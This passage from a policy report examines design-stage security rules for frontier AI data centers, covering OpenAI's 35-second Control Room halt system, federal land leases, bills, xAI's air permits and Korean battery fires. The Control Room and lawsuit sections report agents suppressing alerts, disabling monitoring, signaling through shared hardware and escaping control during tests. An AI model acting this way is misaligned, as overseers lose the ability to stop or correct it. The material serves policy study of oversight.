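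The way researchers work is also an obstacle. In the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. A closed network designed in 2024 would have had to accommodate all those changes, or researchers would have had reasons to open it.

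### The 35-second stop

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number, and a job in which models act as agents must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still permits the job. A halt order withdraws that permission. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused until it recovers.

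OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because that code is uniform and centralized, whereas researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. The company could add the control to a running facility without construction only because, under the existing design, all jobs already obtained their output through a few common routes.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. At those limits, the whole process would take an hour and 35 seconds, and the stop itself would be about 1 percent of that. The September run apparently fell under the same rules but continued for two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill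 Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failed automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have ended. The monitor, itself an AI model, can now send a halt order to Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This could save far more time than cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

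CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room also leaves the job's other code running. It only stops the job from getting more output from the model through the controlled system. A switch that cut the power to the hall would stop that code too, and would not depend on software that an agent might tamper with. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But a power switch would also stop every harmless job in the hall, so staff would probably hesitate to use it.

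### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

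OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

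The reply leaves open whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that monitoring during tests was inadequate. According to the employees, executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule, and the company added no safeguards. If this account is right, OpenAI could have expanded its monitoring at any time, so the difficulty of retrofitting was not the obstacle. A rule about how companies run their tests would then have addressed the problem more directly than a rule about construction.

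California has no design-stage rule to enforce, so its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants a court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes and the claim on profits are probably the larger threats.

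### Do quick repairs weaken the case for design rules?

Someone who doubts the need for design mandates can point to how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work. OpenAI resumed frontier training in a more strongly contained system about ten weeks after it disclosed the July attack. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had resumed them by August 31. Neither company reported rebuilding a data hall. If a company can cut a training cluster off from the internet this quickly, a government could require the same of every existing site and would have less reason to regulate the plans for new ones.

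The opposing argument is that the companies changed only what was easy to change. One example is OpenAI's response to agents signaling through shared hardware. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company added monitoring checks to spot models trying to collaborate. OpenAI did not announce separate machines or new chips, so the hardware channel may still exist. None of the published changes involve shielded rooms, separate power circuits or a physical cap on outgoing data.

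The doubters have the better case so far on containing a model. A model's main way out is the network, and OpenAI closed most of the known routes without construction. However, the first repair failed about a month after the company announced it, and the present system has been running only since October. The events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about theft by a foreign state, because nobody tested the repaired facilities against spies with physical access or compromised chips. The repairs were also quick partly because of public pressure, and employees' earlier private warnings had not led to any repairs.

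### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job, according to CIOL. It also has not explained what improvements would justify reconnecting frontier training to the internet. Three staff members from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, but a former OpenAI safety researcher complains in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that OpenAI limited the scope of their work.

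The largest gap concerns cost. OpenAI acknowledges that the August changes caused significant costs and delays, but it has not given a figure. At the Carnegie study's estimate of nearly $200 million a month in revenue for a 100-megawatt site, 11 idle days would cost about $70 million. That is only a rough upper figure for the September pause, since OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work and has not said how much capacity stood idle. It excludes the engineers' time, the earlier two-week pause and the continuing cost of monitoring. OpenAI has also published no estimate of what the same protections would have cost in the original design, so the possible saving would be unknown even if it disclosed the full cost of the changes.

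## US federal conditions on new AI data centers

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 to try to settle some security questions about frontier AI data centers before construction. The order offered federal land for the data centers on conditions that included security standards and model testing. President Donald Trump revoked it that July, and no developer appears to have signed a lease under it.

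### The terms of Executive Order 14141

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) defines a frontier AI data center as one that a company could use, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. A developer therefore could not have avoided the terms by saying that it meant only to serve customers. The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three suitable sites on their land and hold a competition for them.

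Applicants had to submit construction plans, a description of the AI training they intended to do, and a plan with "proposed lab-security measures, including personnel and material access requirements". The order defines lab-security measures as steps against physical, cyber or other threats to a data center's operation or to the information in it. Developers would have had to think about doors, guards and access before they got the land, early enough to affect the layout. But the plan only had to list measures that "could be associated" with the site's operation, so it did not commit developers to any of them.

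In choosing winners, the departments had to consider the "safety and security measures, including cybersecurity measures, proposed to be implemented at the site", and whether the applicant could carry them out. This was one of 16 criteria, alongside finance, water use and labor standards. The order did not weight the criteria, so an applicant with a weak security plan could still have won.

The binding terms were in the lease, which required developers to accept "adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" for model weights as well as buildings and equipment. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed CAISI in June 2025, had to choose from the standards then available. NIST did not release its own draft for AI data centers until July 2026, so a lease signed on schedule would have relied on general security standards, which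 contain little about shielding AI hardware.

Owners and operators also had to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department to allow "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" developed or run at the site. These were meant to assess national security and other significant risks. The term mainly concerned the models rather than the building, and the order set no consequence for a bad result.

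Finally, the lease had to make clear that private parties "bear all responsibility for paying any costs". The order lists environmental reviews, power lines, decommissioning and a market rent for the land. It did not require anyone to price the security measures in advance, so a developer that ran short of money could still have cut them late in the project.

The order also required the Defense Department to issue regulations with stronger protections for computing hardware and penalties for violations. The Energy Department had to impose similar rules at its own sites, as far as the law allowed. The regulations were due by January 14, 2026, but the target for starting construction was January 1, so the strictest rules could have come after architects had finished the design. The lease terms did not include an inspection of the finished building before it opened, though the regulations might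 have added one.

Qualifiers weakened many of these terms. The two secretaries could drop a requirement for applicants unless they agreed that it served national defense, national security or the public interest, and similar wording applied to the lease terms. A new administration could have removed most of the security conditions without revoking the order.

### The revocation and the four sites

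The departments had to find sites by February 28, 2025, open the competition by March 31 and announce winners by June 30, so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027. In April the Energy Department named 16 possible sites, but it asked companies for information instead of proposals.

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Order 14141 after 190 days. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers federal land and financial support to large projects, such as those with at least $500 million in committed investment. It contains no terms on lab security or model evaluations. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which seem to be about protecting the base.

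The Energy Department never held the original competition, so it cannot have signed a lease from it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes the Idaho solicitation of September 8, which came after the revocation, as the first under Trump. The Defense Department's record is less clear, but it is unlikely to have signed a lease on the original terms. Even if it had met every deadline, it would have had only 23 days between announcing winners and the revocation.

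The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for private development, all with a history of nuclear work. The table combines the department's announcements with two law firms' summaries, Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* and Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

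| Site | Solicitation | Land | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8, 2025 | About 100,000 acres on offer | Expected by December 19, 2025; apparently none announced |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | About 245 acres on offer | Apparently none announced |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | 250 to 450 acres to be leased | Amentum, on July 20, 2026, for a 1-gigawatt data center |
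| Paducah, Kentucky | October 31, 2025 | About 785 acres on offer | Brookfield for a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra for its power, on July 29, 2026 |

Amentum, an engineering contractor, has won only the right to negotiate a lease. NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons work, says the selection is not a final award. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) mentions no signed lease at Paducah either, and Kentucky regulators still had to approve the power agreement.

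At Paducah, the developer may design the campus before it knows who will use it. *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, reports that Brookfield, an investment firm, was still talking to companies that might take the space. Brookfield expects about 30 percent of the $100 billion cost to go toward building the data center and power plant, and the rest toward computers and other equipment. Order 14141 would have required an initial description of the planned training work. Brookfield can't describe that work without a tenant, and it has little reason to pay for shielded rooms that a tenant may not want. A readiness requirement, such as space for shielding and separate power circuits, would suit this kind of project better than a full specification.

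### Security terms in the later solicitations

The Oak Ridge solicitation, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), shows how the emphasis changed.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the project | Applicants propose measures; leases require federal standards | Construction must meet "DOE security requirements", left undefined |
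| Choice of developer | Safety and security are among 16 criteria | Financial return to the government and financial capability count most; none of the five factors is security |
| Model weights | The required standards must protect them | No mention |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the Commerce Department | No mention |
| Foreign involvement | Developers report investors, and the secretaries may exclude some | Majority US ownership, disclosure of foreign ties and reviews throughout the lease |
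| Costs | Developer pays | Developer pays |

The Oak Ridge terms seem designed mainly to protect the government's site from the project. For example, they prohibit structures and activities that would harm site security. A spy could copy model weights from the developer's network without affecting the laboratory next door.

The terms on foreign ownership are stricter. The developer must report a change in its foreign ties within 15 business days, and the department can end the lease if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. Department staff may also enter the property at reasonable times. These powers continue after the data center opens, so they are useful for checking compliance during operation. But a company with only American owners can still have a badly protected network, and a right of entry is of little use unless the lease states what inspectors should look for.

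The final leases could be stricter, because the department reserved the right to add requirements. MeriTalk reports that one of the department's solicitations also requires "cybersecurity compliance", but gives no detail. At Savannah River, any agreement depends on what NNSA calls "safety and security evaluations", so the department could still add AI-specific terms there before construction begins.

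### Leverage through land and loans

The main argument for conditions on federal land is that they need no new law. The Atomic Energy Act already lets the Energy Department lease its property, and as landlord the department can decide what a tenant may build. It can also enforce its conditions by suing the tenant or ending the lease, which nobody can do under a voluntary standard.

A developer will accept the terms of a federal site if they cost less than the site's advantage over the best alternative. By the Carnegie study's estimate, opening a 100-megawatt site a year sooner would be worth more than $500 million, so a company that could do so on federal land should accept security terms that cost $60 million.

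It is doubtful that these federal sites offer an advantage over private land. Hogan Lovells reports that developers in Idaho get land but have to find their own electricity, water and fiber connections. Perkins Coie considers grid connections among the largest risks for new power generation at the four sites. Brookfield expects to finish at Paducah in 2031, about five years after its selection, compared with about two years for the smaller Abilene site. If private land is just as good, even conditions that cost little to meet could drive developers away. The companies that stayed would probably be those already planning strong security, so the conditions would have the least effect on companies with weaker security plans.

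Loans could give the department influence over a project for longer. According to the Oak Ridge solicitation, the department's Loan Programs Office can finance up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years, and it monitors the project until the loan ends. The office could require separate power circuits for each hall as a condition of the loan and check them for decades. However, the law restricts these loans for projects that receive certain other federal support, such as land at below-market rent, so the government may be unable to offer both cheap land and a loan in return for better security. It also has less to offer developers who don't need its money, and Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the department expects the Idaho projects to be viable without direct government funding.

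The other weakness is that a later president can revoke an order, as Trump did. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because the government would have needed grounds to end them or the developer's consent to change them. But a developer would readily consent to dropping an expensive security term. A lease therefore makes it harder for the government to impose new requirements on the developer than to stop enforcing existing ones that protect the public.

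### Bills that would act before operation

An act of Congress could cover private land and would outlast a change of president. Three proposals from 2026 would impose duties on data centers before they operate, but none specifies AI security measures for the building.

Senator Mark Warner's S.5054, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would apply to data centers that need at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they are used for AI. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that new sites would have to submit estimates at least 180 days before operations begin. The estimates would cover water, electricity, backup power and the building's distance from the property line. Six months before opening, a site that takes two years to build already has most of its walls and power lines, so the estimates would tell neighbors what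 to expect but come too late to change much of the design.

Fines could reach $50,000 a day for negligent reporting failures and $100,000 a day for knowing or misleading ones. The higher fine comes to about $3 million a month, or 1.5 percent of what a 100-megawatt site would earn, according to estimates in the Carnegie study. States could choose to enforce the rules themselves, but the bill does not specify which federal agency would collect fines in states that do not.

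The bill's tax provision would have more force. AI data centers would lose an immediate tax deduction for equipment and other property unless the building had a high green-building rating or met an equivalent standard. If a company bought $20 billion of equipment, paid tax at 21 percent and had to spread the deduction evenly over five years instead, the delay would cost it about $700 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. That is about the same as 19 years of fines at the highest daily rate. Congress could reach sites on private land by attaching a security requirement to the same deduction, but the bill doesn't do so.

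Warner's companion bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The agency could not block the release. The bill would apparently not cover a model that a company kept for its own research, which is the case that most concerns the SL5 Task Force.

Senator Ed Markey's plan is closest to a true hold point. The Next Web's *A US senator has a plan to make AI answer* describes a draft bill under which the Federal Communications Commission would have to certify that a data center "will not harm the public interest" before construction could begin. The commission would consider air, water, noise, energy costs, the grid, wildlife and the local economy. A future commission might read "public interest" broadly enough to include the theft of model weights, but the listed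 factors do not suggest that reading, and the commission would need staff who could judge a security design. Markey had not introduced the bill when the article was published.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) on March 25, 2026. It would stop AI data centers from being built or upgraded until Congress passes laws on several subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release. Later data centers would have to meet conditions on electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

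The bill defines an AI data center partly by its physical design. A site above 20 megawatts counts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a rack or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check either feature on a drawing. The ban on upgrades has no exception for safety, so it could stop an operator from adding shielding or separate power circuits to a running site. The condition against subsidies would also prevent a later government from offering money in return for better security.

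None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. The Senate referred S.4214 to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### The rules now in force

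Executive Order 14409, Trump's main order on frontier models, does not affect facility design. Signed on June 2, 2026, it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this voluntary review as "stopping short of formal licensing". The order therefore creates no license that the government could withhold over an unsafe building. The administration has used stronger powers at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but that case concerned a finished model.

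A presidential memorandum signed three days later is more relevant to buildings. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Such help might improve a design if it came early enough, but developers do not have to accept the advice.

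No US federal rule now appears to require AI-specific safety measures in the design of a training facility. Developers need other approvals, such as air permits, but those address different harms. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to existing sites as well as new ones, and companies largely choose their own measures, so it does not require any particular protection in a building's plans.

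## Rules already applied to data centers in Memphis, South Korea and Germany

Air permits are probably the closest that US data center developers come to a binding design-stage requirement. They protect people from power plant exhaust and don't secure model weights, but they apply before construction and involve calculating what the protection costs. One AI company ran dozens of gas turbines without them. South Korea's battery rules and Germany's waste heat rules are newer, so there is much less evidence about compliance with them.

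### The cost test in US air permits

The Clean Air Act bars anyone from building a "major emitting facility" without a permit. The threshold for a gas turbine plant of the kind xAI built is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed against the company. The threshold applies to what the plant could emit, so an owner can't avoid the permit requirement by promising to run the turbines below capacity.

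The permit sets an emission limit based on the best available control technology, or BACT. The act defines this as the largest reduction that the permitting agency, usually a state one, finds achievable for that plant after considering energy, environmental and economic costs. Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* sets out the five steps that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends:

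1. List every control technology. For nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, the list would include water injection, which cools the flame, and selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust chemically.
2. Remove the options that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Examine the costs and side effects of the most effective option, and move down the list only if there is good reason to reject it.
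5. Select the best remaining option and set the limit accordingly.

In step 4, the applicant has to show substantial or unique objections to the strictest control on technical, environmental or economic grounds (Wilson, Martin and Friedland, 2011).

In an invented case, a turbine would emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls. Catalytic reduction would remove 90 tons for $900,000 a year, and water injection would remove 60 tons for $240,000. The average cost per ton is

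annual cost / tons removed

which gives $10,000 for catalytic reduction and $4,000 for water injection. Agencies can also consider the extra cost of the better option, which here is $660,000 for another 30 tons, or $22,000 a ton. The applicant would call that excessive, and the agency would compare it with what similar plants have paid. No national price per ton settles the argument, so two states could set different limits for the same turbine.

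Under BACT, the applicant calculates a control's cost to determine whether the control is necessary. Nobody has to reserve the money in the project budget, unlike with a costed requirement. The permit compensates by setting a limit the plant must meet continuously once it is running. In Mississippi, the owner must also certify the construction to the state before starting operations.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

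xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs data centers called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, for its Grok models. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains that the grid could not supply Colossus 2 on the company's schedule. xAI therefore installed gas turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It had already used unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1.

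| Date | Site | Turbines without an air permit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | About 105 MW |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 MW |
| August 1, 2025 | Southaven | 3 | Not given |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | About 400 MW |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | 495 MW |
| May 2026 | Southaven | 46 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 | Not given |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | About 1,775 MW |

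The figures up to January 2026 are the NAACP's allegations, based partly on consultants' emails and aerial photographs. The later counts come from Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In mid-July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a count from regulators' emails that was out of date by the end of the month.

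In Memphis, the county health department accepted that turbines staying less than a year needed no permit. The department issued one in July 2025 for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones arrived. The permit limits nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. Residents' groups appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted six to one that December to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute. The county does not appear to have imposed a penalty.

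xAI contacted the regulator before installing anything in Southaven. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it believed it could run the turbines without permits. The department agreed four days later, on two conditions: each turbine had to remain on its trailer and leave within 12 months. The department set no limit on the number of turbines. In May 2026, when there were 46, it said xAI did not have to give notice before adding more.

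Meanwhile, the state was processing a permit for a permanent plant on the same site, with 41 other turbines. It published a draft on January 16, 2026, and held a hearing on February 17. More than 200 residents attended and nobody spoke in favor, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). By the time the state issued the permit in March, roughly 20 unpermitted turbines were already powering Colossus 2, as E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports. The permit does not cover the turbines on trailers. In April, the NAACP and two other groups appealed the permit, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

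A comparison with the permanent plant suggests what a permit would have changed. That plant is allowed to emit 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1,200 megawatts, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines on trailers could emit 1,700 tons a year from 495 megawatts, or 3.4 tons per megawatt, nearly ten times the permanent plant's rate. xAI chose to equip 14 of those turbines with catalytic reduction. The other 13 relied on water injection, and the NAACP says the best controls could cut their emissions by about 90 percent or more.

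That comparison is between a legal limit and a plaintiff's estimate, and the permanent turbines were still delayed in July, so nobody can yet compare the two plants' actual emissions. Catalytic reduction was available, since xAI was already using it on about half of the machines. A BACT review would probably have required the company to explain why the rest did not need it.

### The lawsuit and the possible penalties

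The NAACP sued xAI on April 14, 2026, under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. Neither the state nor the EPA was taking the company to court. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Pentagon supported the request with a statement that the continued availability of xAI's model was a matter of "paramount national security". The EPA backed the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

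The EPA's own rules made this position awkward. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026), a law firm analysis, points out that the agency had written in January that a turbine on a trailer can count as stationary. However, the same rulemaking excluded some portable turbines, and the parties may dispute whether the rulemaking affects preconstruction permits.

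In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Trump administration join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but denied its request to dismiss the case, according to Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". The case can now proceed, but the court has not ordered a penalty. It had not decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

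xAI argues that the turbines were mobile and temporary, that it relied on the state's letter, and that the plaintiffs have no right to sue. It also says it is removing the turbines as permanent power becomes available, and is investing in emission controls and sound walls. The point about the letter is a fair one. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, though she held that the court was not bound by it. A company with written approval has not simply ignored a rule. But xAI proposed the exemption itself and then expanded from 18 turbines to 69 while relying on it.

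The state also relaxed one of its two conditions. In an order agreed with xAI on July 30, it allowed 13 turbines to stay beyond 12 months, three of them for up to five extra months, because the permanent turbines were late. The company must retire all 69 between August 18, 2026, and July 14, 2027. It also agreed to emissions monitoring (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*). Environmental groups objected that the order would allow another year of illegal pollution (Memphis Flyer, *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*). After the October ruling, the state said the decision did not bind it because it was not a party to the case.

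The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. Gaffney cites an industry estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts in the complaint could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, and the maximum penalty for a single violation would be less than 1 percent of that revenue. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year, or more than a fifth of that revenue. How the court counts violations could therefore matter more than the daily rate. The revenue figures are rough, because a training site may earn little directly.

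Courts can impose large penalties under these rules. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) describes a $100 million penalty this year in a case about a Michigan coke plant. But such penalties come long after the pollution. An order to stop the turbines would affect xAI much more, because delays at a data center this size are so expensive.

xAI has less of an excuse over water pollution. Mississippi requires a permit before construction to prevent rain from washing debris and chemicals off the site. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that xAI's subsidiary asked for permits in 2026, but state officials learned at a meeting in July that it had already started work on about 30 acres. Inspectors visited the next day and found no protection around storm drains at one property. The state says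 it will seek the maximum of $25,000 a day.

SpaceX told investors that the penalty could reach $6.1 million, equivalent to 244 days at that rate. The two sides were still negotiating in late October. The penalty would be heavy by local standards, since TechRadar's *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* mentions earlier stormwater fines of $4,200 and $10,200. It would also be about 0.03 percent of the $20 billion the company plans to spend on its new Southaven data center.

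xAI is one company and an unusually hasty one, so its record does not reveal how often data center builders evade permits. But the case does show who may be left to enforce a rule when a government wants the facility to open. The state, the EPA, the Justice Department and the Pentagon all took xAI's side in some way, and only the right of private citizens to sue kept the permit question alive. A design-stage rule for AI security without such a right would depend entirely on agencies whose own government may be a customer of the company.

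The definition of the regulated facility matters just as much. xAI's exemption depended on trailers and a 12-month limit, and a rule for training facilities that exempted temporary or modular computer halls could create a similar loophole.

### Building before the permit

The EPA is considering changes that would weaken the permit as a hold point. The current rule bars developers from installing foundations and underground pipes for polluting equipment before they have a permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). In May 2026 the agency proposed letting them build parts that emit nothing, such as building shells and certain concrete pads, before getting a permit. The EPA argues that this would speed up construction without harming health.

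That is plausible for air pollution, because a developer can often still change the turbines after pouring the concrete. It would be a poor model for AI security, because an inspector who first saw the plans after the shell was finished could not easily have walls moved or shielding added. Regulators may also find it harder to refuse a permit once the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

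A rule that took effect on October 26, 2026, limits the EPA's ability to reopen preconstruction decisions when it reviews a plant's operating permit. If the public had a chance to comment on the original decision and challenge it in court, a mistake about which controls the plant needs will therefore be harder to correct later.

The EPA has also issued guidance that power plants with no connection to the grid fall outside its Acid Rain Program, which requires continuous emissions monitoring. Grist's *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* notes that several experts think the program never covered such plants. Either way, a state may have no continuous record of whether a data center's private power plant keeps its pollution controls on. It would then know much more about the plant's approved design than about whether the plant complies once it is running.

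### Old power plants and the 1999 lawsuits

Power companies have a longer record with these permits than data center developers. The preconstruction rules, known as New Source Review, exempt older plants until their owners make a "major modification". Owners kept many old coal plants running for decades with work they described as routine maintenance. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies on the EPA's behalf, alleging they had made major modifications without permits.

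American Electric Power settled one of the resulting cases in 2007, eight years after the first lawsuits, and the plants could keep operating in the meantime. The company agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls and pay a $15 million civil penalty. The penalty was about 0.3 percent of the cost of the controls, so the order to retrofit was far more significant.

Economists have asked whether the exemption encouraged owners to put off upgrades. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that, under the threat of enforcement, owners spent less on capital improvements at coal plants that risked losing their exemption. It found no clear effect on emissions or on the plants' use of other inputs, such as fuel. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) examined factories in New York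 State, where the rules appeared to discourage modifications but did little to speed up the closure of old plants.

The evidence supports the claim that grandfathering delays investment, but it is weaker on whether the delay increases pollution. Not upgrading a plant can increase pollution by leaving the plant less efficient, but it can also limit pollution by preventing the owner from expanding production. Neither study shows that the country would have been better off without strict rules for new plants.

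A similar exemption for AI facilities would probably work differently. A coal boiler can last for decades, but AI operators replace chips every three to six years. If replacing the chips counted as a major modification, most exemptions would expire within a few years. Operators would have a reason to delay new chips, but competition would make that much more expensive than delaying an upgrade was for a coal plant. This rule would work better for protections built into the chips than for shielding.

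### Battery fires in Pangyo and Daejeon

South Korea changed its data center rules after a lithium-ion battery caught fire on October 15, 2022, in the basement of a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul. The operator, SK C&C, cut the building's power so that firefighters could use water. This shut down KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, and its owner, Kakao, needed more than five days to restore all its services.

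The science ministry's investigation found that SK C&C had not fully separated the batteries from other backup power equipment, and that power cables ran above them. It also found that Kakao had concentrated important management tools at Pangyo, so it could not switch smoothly to its other sites.

Parliament amended three laws that December, placing large private data centers and online services under stricter disaster-planning duties from 2023. The ministry also strengthened its technical rules on monitoring batteries and on separating them from other power equipment, which is a typical design-stage measure.

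On September 26, 2025, batteries caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service. The batteries shared the fifth floor with servers. The fire led to the shutdown of 709 government systems and destroyed an online drive holding about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. After the Pangyo fire, the center's management had said that it could restore services within three hours if the site were lost. Full recovery took more than two months.

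The rules made after the Pangyo fire were aimed at private operators, and they appear not to have covered the Daejeon center because it belonged to the government. The Daejeon fire is therefore better evidence of a gap in coverage than of a failure of the rules, since the government had imposed stricter duties on companies than on a site that its own services depended on.

Police attributed the fire to careless work. It started during a retrofit meant to make the building safer, while contractors were moving the batteries to the basement, away from the servers. The contractors had not cut the power at the control units on the battery racks or properly insulated the equipment.

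Better working practices could have prevented the fire without any change to the building, but a better layout would have reduced the damage and made the move unnecessary. This adds a cost to the earlier comparison between building a measure in and retrofitting it. If the work has a probability q of causing an accident with a loss of D, the expected cost of leaving the measure out becomes

p(r + L + qD)

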